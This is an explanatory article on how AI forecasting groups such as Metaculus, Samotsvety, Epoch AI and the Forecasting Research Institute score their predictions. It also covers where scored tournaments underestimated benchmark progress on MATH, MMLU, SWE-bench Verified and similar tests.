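# How AI forecasting groups changed their methods after repeated misses, and whether their errors shrank

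## The forecasting groups, how forecasts are scored, and what would count as improvement

AI forecasting means making numerical predictions about the future of artificial intelligence, such as the score that the best system will reach on a given test next year, the chance that a government will pass a certain law, or the year in which machines will be able to do most of the work that people do. The forecasts are meant for grant-makers, policy-makers and researchers who have to plan around these things. Forecasters were badly surprised several times after 2020, mostly because scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems for AI systems) rose faster than they had expected.

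Since then, forecasters have begun to ask shorter questions, put the same questions to expert panels repeatedly, extend measured trends, and sometimes grade their own scenarios in public. It is hard to tell whether these changes made anyone more accurate, partly because the people making the forecasts changed along with the methods, and partly because two accuracy scores are seldom comparable.

### Seven groups and the people who moved between them

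Three of the seven groups most important to this history predate the surprises. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014, out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes. It is best known for surveying machine-learning researchers, but also studies hardware trends and historical jumps in technology. Metaculus is a website where thousands of volunteers post probabilities. It combines these into a running median called the Community Prediction. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015. Samotsvety is a small team of unusually accurate forecasters. The EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* credits its start mainly to Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. The team has no clear founding date, but the record in its *Team achievements* begins with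 a first place in 2020 on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER.

The other four are younger. Epoch AI began as a group of volunteers who started collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and became an organisation after their 2022 paper on the computing power used in training. Its *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022. Epoch AI publishes databases, model evaluations and trend analyses. Beth Barnes set up METR's predecessor inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022. The team, then called ARC Evals, later became a separate nonprofit. METR is strictly a measuring group. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Other people have used it to make forecasts.

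The Forecasting Research Institute introduced itself soon after finishing a 2022 tournament in which more than 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research helped set the standard for measuring forecasting accuracy. The institute has run a recurring panel of AI experts since November 2025. The youngest group is the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo formed in October 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It writes detailed scenarios, most famously *AI 2027*, and maintains a quantitative model of when AI will automate AI research.

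The field is small, and people move between its groups. Lifland went from Samotsvety to the AI Futures Project, where he is a research lead and a lead author of the model. Kokotajlo and Tegan McCaslin are both past contributors to AI Impacts, and McCaslin later joined the core team of the Forecasting Research Institute. Tamay Besiroglu led strategy for Metaculus before he co-founded Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*. Ajeya Cotra built the "biological anchors" model, an influential early method for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, and is now on METR's technical staff. She was still a senior advisor at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, when Robert Wiblin interviewed her on 20 October 2025.

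The forecasters also sometimes prompt one another's forecasts, so the seven forecasts are not seven independent opinions. Samotsvety (2023) revised its dates for advanced AI because Epoch AI had asked for an update. In December 2024, Cotra used a survey by Sage, which Lifland co-founded, to register predictions for the end of 2025, which she describes on Planned Obsolescence.

The groups' own accounts mostly do not describe reforms prompted by missed forecasts. AI Impacts says it took up the subject because so few people had researched it. Epoch AI's volunteers wanted rigour in place of "hype and vibes". METR wants the world to have early warning of dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to address gaps in the science of forecasting, such as how to handle rare events and outcomes decades away. When Samotsvety changed its forecast dates in 2023, it cited more time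 to think, year-by-year reasoning about progress, and hands-on use of current systems. Metaculus defended its record on AI that year.

The AI Futures Project, the newest group, grew out of a perceived success. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded it to write the promised sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 scenario, which the project's staff page calls a forecast that "held up well". The project is also the most open of the groups about its errors. In February 2026 it published a grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, and it gave its next revision, in April, a subtitle about updating in both directions.

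None of this proves that misses had no influence. Organisations write founding statements for donors and recruits, and few open with other people's mistakes, let alone their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of posts has a check of the 2022 tournament's near-term accuracy in September 2025 and the launch of the expert panel ten weeks later. That order suggests a link but doesn't establish that the check prompted the panel.

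Four of the seven groups did not exist when forecasters made the early, badly missed predictions, which complicates the comparison. If forecasts from 2025 beat forecasts from 2021, the cause may be better methods or different forecasters. The cleanest evidence comes from cases where forecasters answered similar questions twice and either the people or at least the instrument stayed the same.

### Medians, intervals and the Brier score

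Forecasters give a single probability for a yes-or-no event and a probability distribution for a date or quantity. They usually summarise the distribution by its median (the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below) and an interval. One of the eight members who took part in Samotsvety's 2023 exercise gave a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2025, 50% by 2037 and 90% by 2075. That member's median is 2037, and the 80% interval runs from 2025 to 2075.

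A group's forecast depends partly on how it combines its members' distributions. The eight medians ran from 2034 to 2060, and Samotsvety reported their mean, 2041, which is three years later than their median, 2038. Samotsvety also gave an 80% interval of 2030 to 2053. That interval describes how far the forecasters disagreed with one another, and it is less than half as wide as the fifty years that the single member above allowed for. A reader who takes it for the group's uncertainty about the date will think the group far more confident than its members were.

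Scoring starts at resolution, the settling of a question against a stated source on a stated date. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the 10% forecast scores 0.01.

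| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

One bad score does not make a bad forecaster, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Over many questions the average is what counts. If events of a certain kind really happen with frequency *q*, and a forecaster always says *p*, the expected Brier score is

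(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term is the difficulty of the questions, which changing *p* cannot reduce. If a forecaster says 10% for events that happen 30% of the time, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.21. The total of 0.25 is the same score the forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. Most of it comes from the difficulty of the questions, since someone who knew the true frequency would still have scored 0.21.

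The logarithmic score is an alternative: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two rules part company at the extremes. Moving from 10% to 1% on an event that then occurs raises the Brier score by about a fifth but doubles the logarithmic score, and a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinitely bad one. The choice matters for AI, where the embarrassing cases have often been small probabilities on things that came to pass. (Some sites flip the sign so that higher is better, which has misled at least one careful reader of Metaculus's track record.)

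### Calibration, bias and a disputed 0.207

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should happen. Bias is error that tends in one direction. A forecaster can be miscalibrated without being biased. For example, if a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten benchmark scores, about eight of the intervals should contain the result. If four results fall outside, the forecaster was overconfident. If all four are above their intervals, rather than two above and two below, the forecaster also expected slower progress than occurred. Wider intervals would contain more of the results but wouldn't correct that bias.

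A 2023 dispute over Metaculus showed how little a single average can settle. A critic had called its forecasts on AI "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of questions. Three Metaculus staff members replied with results for all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207. A second aggregate, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, scored 0.182.

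They argued mainly that a middling average may reflect hard questions, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average when a question's true probability lies between 30% and 70%. They also simulated the 64 questions assuming a perfectly calibrated crowd, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score was therefore worse than a perfectly calibrated crowd would usually get, but chance could easily explain the difference.

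That is a fair answer to the "near chance" claim, but only weak support for the forecasts. The results on 64 questions are consistent with good calibration but, as the staff conceded, do not establish it. The simulation also treated the questions as independent. If AI progress as a whole runs ahead of expectations, many forecasts will be wrong together, so the 64 questions provide less information than 64 independent ones would. The staff also suspected that AI questions are harder than most, but had not measured this.

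For questions about quantities, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats "the result will be below this" as a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and averages the Brier scores. On 88 such questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.096. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172, so the crowd's error was 44% below that baseline. On the yes-or-no questions, its error was only 17% below the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The second aggregate, which was ahead on yes-or-no questions, did slightly worse than the Community Prediction on quantities, scoring 0.103. Pushing forecasts towards the extremes helps when a crowd is underconfident but hurts when it is overconfident, as this crowd had been in its worst misses on quantities.

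Such baselines are examples of a reference forecast, a simple rule against which to compare forecasters. Always saying 50% is very easy to beat. In a field where many quantities grow steadily, "the trend continues" is much harder to beat, and "no change" suits quantities that seldom move. An expert who beats the 50% rule but does worse than a straight line extended from last year's data has added nothing to that simple extrapolation.

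Another way to account for question difficulty is to compare people who answered the same questions. Samotsvety's relative score on INFER in 2021 was −3.259, against −0.889 for the next-best team and −0.267 for the platform's professional forecasters. This is strong evidence that the team was better than its rivals, but relative scores don't measure how accurate anyone was in absolute terms, and they don't reveal mistakes that every competitor makes. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a "difficulty-adjusted" Brier score to compare language models as forecasters, and reported 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. These scores can't be used to conclude that either model is better than the Metaculus crowd, which scored 0.207, because the questions were different.

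### Reduced error and shifted error

Error has fallen if forecasts are closer to the outcomes than earlier forecasts of similar difficulty and forecast horizon. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and its resolution, and is unrelated to METR's time horizon. It can distort a score even within one question. Metaculus averages a forecast's score over the time the question stays open. If a crowd's forecast is 10% for the first year and 90% for the next two, and the event happens, the average score is about 0.28, but anyone who acted on the forecast in the first year relied on one that scored 0.81.

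Much of what looks like improvement is error that has changed direction or shifted to another target. A forecaster who guessed 12 points too low on a benchmark last year and 12 points too high this year has an average signed error of zero but is as inaccurate as before. Forecasts of benchmark scores can also become very good while forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, revenue or scientific output stay poor. Metaculus warned that a good record across its varied AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

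Shortening the horizon has a similar effect. Next quarter's score is easier to predict than the score in five years, so a group that switches to short questions should see its average improve even if it has learned nothing. The switch may still be sensible, since short questions give feedback while it is useful, but success on them does not justify claims about the distant future. Samotsvety attached a similar caution to its 2023 dates, noting that its record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

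The shift from individual error to shared error is the easiest to miss, because every forecaster's score can improve while the group's average gets worse. Suppose ten forecasters are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors are independent. Averaging their forecasts cancels most of the error and leaves the group off by about 3 points. If all ten then adopt the same trend line, which is typically off by 8 points, each forecaster becomes more accurate, but the group's average is now also off by 8 points, more than twice as much as before.

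Lastly, errors can go unmeasured when forecasters make claims that nobody can score. Samotsvety defined artificial general intelligence by a demanding version of the Turing test, then asked its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" and not "as is". The instruction avoids silly edge cases, but it also means that two honest people could disagree about whether the event has happened. For questions that resolve too far in the future to check, the Forecasting Research Institute has proposed to explore reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about questions that will not resolve in their lifetimes, but a forecaster who makes the same mistake as the other group still gets full marks.

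## What scored tournaments begun before 2023 got wrong

The best-documented errors about AI come from three forecasting tournaments that started before 2023. Their organisers fixed the questions in advance, collected numerical probabilities and rewarded accuracy, so nobody can later revise what the forecasters believed. In all three, forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Two of the tournaments also included questions on subjects such as computing power, publication counts and climate technology, where forecasters mostly expected too much.

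### A 38-point miss on MATH

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the highest score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. That comes to about $20 per person per question, Steinhardt noted in his review of the first results, *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

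| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high-school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

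In August 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The crowd expected that score to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. The crowd's forecast for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but systems came within two points of it three years early. Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. By comparison, the worst miss in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is 20 points.

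Almost all of the 38-point error on MATH came from one release. Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had resolved a day earlier. The error is therefore a poor measure of how badly the forecasters misjudged the general pace of progress.

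That doesn't justify their probability distributions, however. If one paper can raise a score by more than 40 points, forecasters should give that possibility some weight, and the crowd gave it almost none. A commenter on the review pointed to a precedent in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. He thought even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted this was hindsight.

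The low pay might explain the result, as might Hypermind's interface, which limited how widely a forecaster could spread probability. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who had published his own predictions for the contest, thought the limit mattered for MMLU. He gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, his own 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result. But he was 90% confident that the MATH result would still have landed above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, made with a tool that had no such limit. The MATH result of 50.3% was at roughly the 75th percentile of that forecast, so a well-paid team with an excellent record had given about a 75% chance that systems would still score below it in 2026.

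Steinhardt suspected, on little evidence, that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He himself had expected less progress than the crowd did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. No researchers had registered numerical forecasts, so he challenged them and himself to do so for the following year.

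### Who did better in the second year

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 on 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after the miss. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

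The Hypermind crowd, which had made the original mistake, forecast again. Its forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt's, so its members had more information than he did and could read his published predictions. Their distribution for MATH was narrower than his and still contained the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Their MMLU median was 72.5% in July, when Steinhardt publicly called it too low because merely combining the strengths of two existing models would have given about 74.2%. If the median stayed near 72.5% until the close, the crowd's error on MMLU grew from 10 points to 14.

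A participant suggested in a comment that Hypermind's traders may have known less about the subject, and that the site's display of current scores could have pulled uninformed forecasts downwards. The participant also wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the previous year. The crowd seems to have learned from its miss on MATH, where results had surprised it most, without applying the lesson to language models more generally.

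Progress was also slower in the second year. The MATH record rose by 19 points, compared with 43 the year before, so a forecaster who reacted to Minerva by expecting another jump of that size would have badly overestimated. Steinhardt acknowledged that two questions can't separate skill from luck, but he did compare the result with his written reasoning to see whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several sources of improvement on MATH and found it easy to imagine a combined gain of 14 points. By his count the gain was 18. He guessed that the largest part, about 8 points, came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which its developers had intended only as a formatting step. He had also forgotten that newer models would train on more data. His forecast was good partly because the errors in his reasoning happened to be small or to offset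 one another.

Later writers have drawn both more pessimistic and more optimistic lessons from this second round than it supports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents it as another underestimate, although the MATH result was slightly below the middle of the forecast it cites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. Steinhardt's data can't show that, because the first year's "experts" were people he had talked to in hallways, while the second year's were entrants in a different tournament who wrote down numbers for a small reward. He attributed the second group's better results to selection and effort. The second round is good evidence that accurate one-year forecasts were possible in mid-2022, but not that the people who had missed in 2021 had improved.

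### Opposite errors on Metaculus

Steinhardt's questions on AI systems covered only four benchmarks. The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, had a much wider range. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023) scored these in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, using Metaculus's weighted combination of the forecasts when each question closed.

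To test for bias, Prieto found the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's distribution. These percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 if forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, and bunch near the top if the crowd regularly expects slower progress than occurs. He reversed the scale for questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread, so the tournament as a whole showed no evidence of bias.

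When he divided the questions into four categories, he found that the Metaculus crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain. The overall result showed no clear bias because the errors cancelled out. A reader who saw only that result would have missed the crowd's consistent underestimation of benchmark progress, the measure that later surprised people most.

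One possible explanation, which Prieto raises but doubts, is that AI improved quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lagged behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a few of the machines near the top had no graphics processors. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT or shortly after that of GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about the boom that followed. The benchmark bias is easier to interpret, since a benchmark score at least measures what an AI system can do on the test.

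Besides being biased, the tournament's forecasts scored poorly. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The tournament averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. The AI questions may have been harder than most, but the prize money didn't raise scores to the site's average. An earlier series of Metaculus questions on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, averaged 1.766, but it had only 11 resolved questions about quantities and used a hand-picked group of top forecasters and AI safety experts.

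The crowd was also overconfident. When its forecasts were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd had been calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Few of the biggest misses can be explained by a late paper like Minerva. Prieto found no case in which a paper came out the day before resolution and transformed the score.

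His most awkward finding for later reformers is that the crowd did no better on questions that resolved within a year than on those that took about two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, but nothing in these scores suggests that forecasters would be more accurate at the near end of that range than at the far end. The evidence is weak, since a moderate effect could easily go undetected in 69 questions on very different subjects, and the questions with the longest horizons had not yet resolved. Larger crowds didn't do better either, although every question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding more people to a group of that size usually makes little difference.

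### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

Neither Steinhardt nor Prieto could properly compare different kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, partly to make that comparison. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the other half were experts on the threats under discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of their own kind, and then in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts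 on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them that year in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the outcomes were about what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

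| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark score, such a probability depends on how wide a range the scorer draws around the result, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either group's average. The experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were still poor. If we treat the Olympiad gold as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has one of 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. The logarithmic score, where lower is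 also better, separates the groups more clearly, at 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests.

Steinhardt had predicted much of this. In August 2023, before the 2024 scores were known, he compared the tournament's forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus, whose members had an extra year of data. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, an outcome the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. He concluded that both groups were probably overconfident and that the experts were closer to the truth, and the scores published in 2025 support his conclusions.

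The tournament also recorded forecasts from the same people before and after a miss. In the first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%. They had not accounted for Minerva, which had just reached 50%. By the final stage they had raised their forecasts a great deal, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Yet they still gave the eventual MATH score only a 9.3% chance. They had adjusted for the progress already reported but hardly for the possibility of more like it, which is much the same mistake the Hypermind crowd made on MMLU.

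Debate also pushed some forecasts down. On a question about AI computing in 2030, the experts started well above the superforecasters, and after the discussion they lowered their forecast by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. That question has not resolved, so the experts may have been right to lower their forecast. But bringing two groups together improves accuracy only if the group with the better forecast does more of the persuading.

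The rest of the tournament is evidence against a general rule that AI experts should replace superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

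In both fields, the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or experts may tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, in which case the AI experts were lucky that their field advanced quickly. Four related AI outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

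### Two simple rules that individuals did not beat

The institute also compared the participants with two simple reference forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual forecasters didn't beat either of them, but they did outperform a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. After four months of research, argument and revision, that median showed weak signs of beating a forecast of "no change" but no demonstrable advantage over simply extending the past trend.

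This is the strongest support in the three tournaments for the later turn to explicit trend lines, but it is limited. The comparison pools questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and AI. According to the institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. "No change" is nearly always right on a question such as whether a country will use a biological weapon, and a thoughtful forecaster who allows a 3% chance scores slightly worse each time it is. "No change" would have been a very poor forecast for MATH, so its good overall record must come from the other subjects, and the trend rule's record may also come largely from them.

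MATH also shows that extrapolation is harder to apply than it sounds. When Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021, researchers had tried only a couple of models on the benchmark, and nobody could have drawn a meaningful line through the results. A year later there were two annual scores, 6.9% and 50.3%. A straight line through them gives 93.7% for June 2023, 24 points above the actual score of 69.6%. That score fell within the ranges expected by Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and even the Hypermind crowd. Extrapolation needs a quantity with a reasonably long and steady history, which a new benchmark rarely has. The case for trend lines in AI therefore depends on finding measures with longer, steadier histories than individual benchmark scores.

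Short-run accuracy did not show whose views on distant risks deserve the most trust, although the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

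## Short questions settled by benchmark scores

A forecaster who won't learn until 2030 that a 2022 forecast was wrong can repeat the mistake for eight years. Metaculus had this problem. In March 2023, its artificial-intelligence category held 199 questions, only 50 of which had resolved, and the average question was due to resolve 30 years after it was posted.

Forecasters have since used more questions about the best score on a named benchmark at the end of the year. These questions can be settled within months, and a published score leaves less room for dispute than a definition of artificial general intelligence. Some disputes remain because someone has to decide which scores count.

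### What counts as a score

The best-documented examples come from AI 2025, the survey in which Cotra registered her predictions for that year. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project. In one question, respondents predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. This benchmark has 500 real problems from public software projects, and a system solves one if its fix passes automatic tests. AI Digest named itself as the source for the result, so its staff would choose between competing claims.

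Most of the question's text defines a fair result. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, a prediction-market copy of the question, gives the full rules. A system could use any tools and supporting software that gave it no systematic advantage over human engineers, but no more computing power than a human's wages for the same task would buy. If there was evidence that a model had trained on the problems, AI Digest would adjust or disqualify its score.

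The number of attempts a model was allowed depended on how people do the same work. On SWE-bench Verified only one attempt counted, because engineers cannot normally check several fixes against the hidden tests and submit the one that passes. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, allowed up to ten attempts. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025* explains that such competitions usually let human teams submit more than once. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, the organisers accepted a model that had made 128 attempts at each problem and kept the best, because this cost less than paying human experts.

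Such a rule can decide whether a headline result counts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) excluded that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. Five months later, the highest score they accepted was 70%.

AI companies do not always run a test in the form that a question specifies. The Cybench question covered all 40 original tasks, but according to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic had rebuilt only 39. Its model solved 32 of those, for a final score of 82%. The RE-Bench question specified seven tasks, but the final score covers only five. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing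 its review of the survey. These discrepancies make differences of a few points hard to interpret, but they don't overturn the survey's main findings.

### Metaculus before and after the change

Metaculus's older AI questions included ones on export bans, funding for AI companies and the popularity of research fields. One of the best known asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The 2023 dispute over the site's accuracy concerned this mix of questions. The Brier score of 0.237 that the critic calculated for the AI questions looked especially poor beside the crowd's 0.126 on all subjects. A forecaster who always answered 36.5%, the share of those AI questions that resolved "yes", would have scored slightly better, at 0.232, although nobody could have known that share in advance.

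Both sides had little data. The critic's analysis of what made forecasts accurate used 33 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus replied with an analysis of 152 questions from four overlapping categories, some of them about quantities. A reader pointed out that Metaculus staff had an obvious conflict of interest and asked for the data and code. The staff directed readers to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger unfinished project.

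The dispute also showed how much a score depends on when the forecasts are taken. The time-averaged score was 0.126, but another reader got 0.092 for roughly the same questions because Metaculus's default setting scores only the forecasts that stood at resolution. The site had just eight questions with forecasts made five years ahead that could be scored, so its record provided almost no evidence about long-range accuracy, on AI or anything else. Metaculus said it planned further analyses.

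Later Metaculus questions are much narrower. In September 2024 a user community on the site asked when a model would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025 another community, from Harvard's AI safety student team, asked what the best score on the same benchmark would be at the end of that year. Metaculus also hosted copies of the AI 2025 questions.

These questions resolve sooner, but few people answered them. The older AI questions had attracted about 100 forecasters each on average. The Harvard community's question, Metaculus's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), was open for eight days and drew ten forecasters. Their median was 94.2%, and they gave only a 25% chance to anything below 90.5%. The result was 80.9%. On the copies of the survey questions, Metaculus at one point showed a median of 77.3% from four forecasters for SWE-bench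 Verified and 14% from five for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best system reached 40.7% on FrontierMath. There were too few forecasters to tell whether the Metaculus crowd had become better at forecasting AI, and a median on a well-known site may represent only a handful of people.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI 2025 had a much larger crowd, with 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

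| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1.0 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

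These are good forecasts by the standard of 2021, when a crowd missed MATH by 38 points over a slightly shorter period, and the errors ran in both directions. On FrontierMath, the combined median of 40% was within a point of the result because it averaged out larger errors by two groups. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

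The biggest miss, on the hacking benchmark Cybench, was at least partly due to an outdated baseline. The survey gave 35% as the best score, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model, which Binksmith and colleagues did not know when they wrote the question. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

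Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and a little over a third of those who answered each question gave usable ones. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, and the average across the five benchmarks was about 81%. That is almost exactly the intended 80%, but the hundreds of intervals are a much weaker test of calibration than their number suggests, because they were all forecasts of the same five related numbers.

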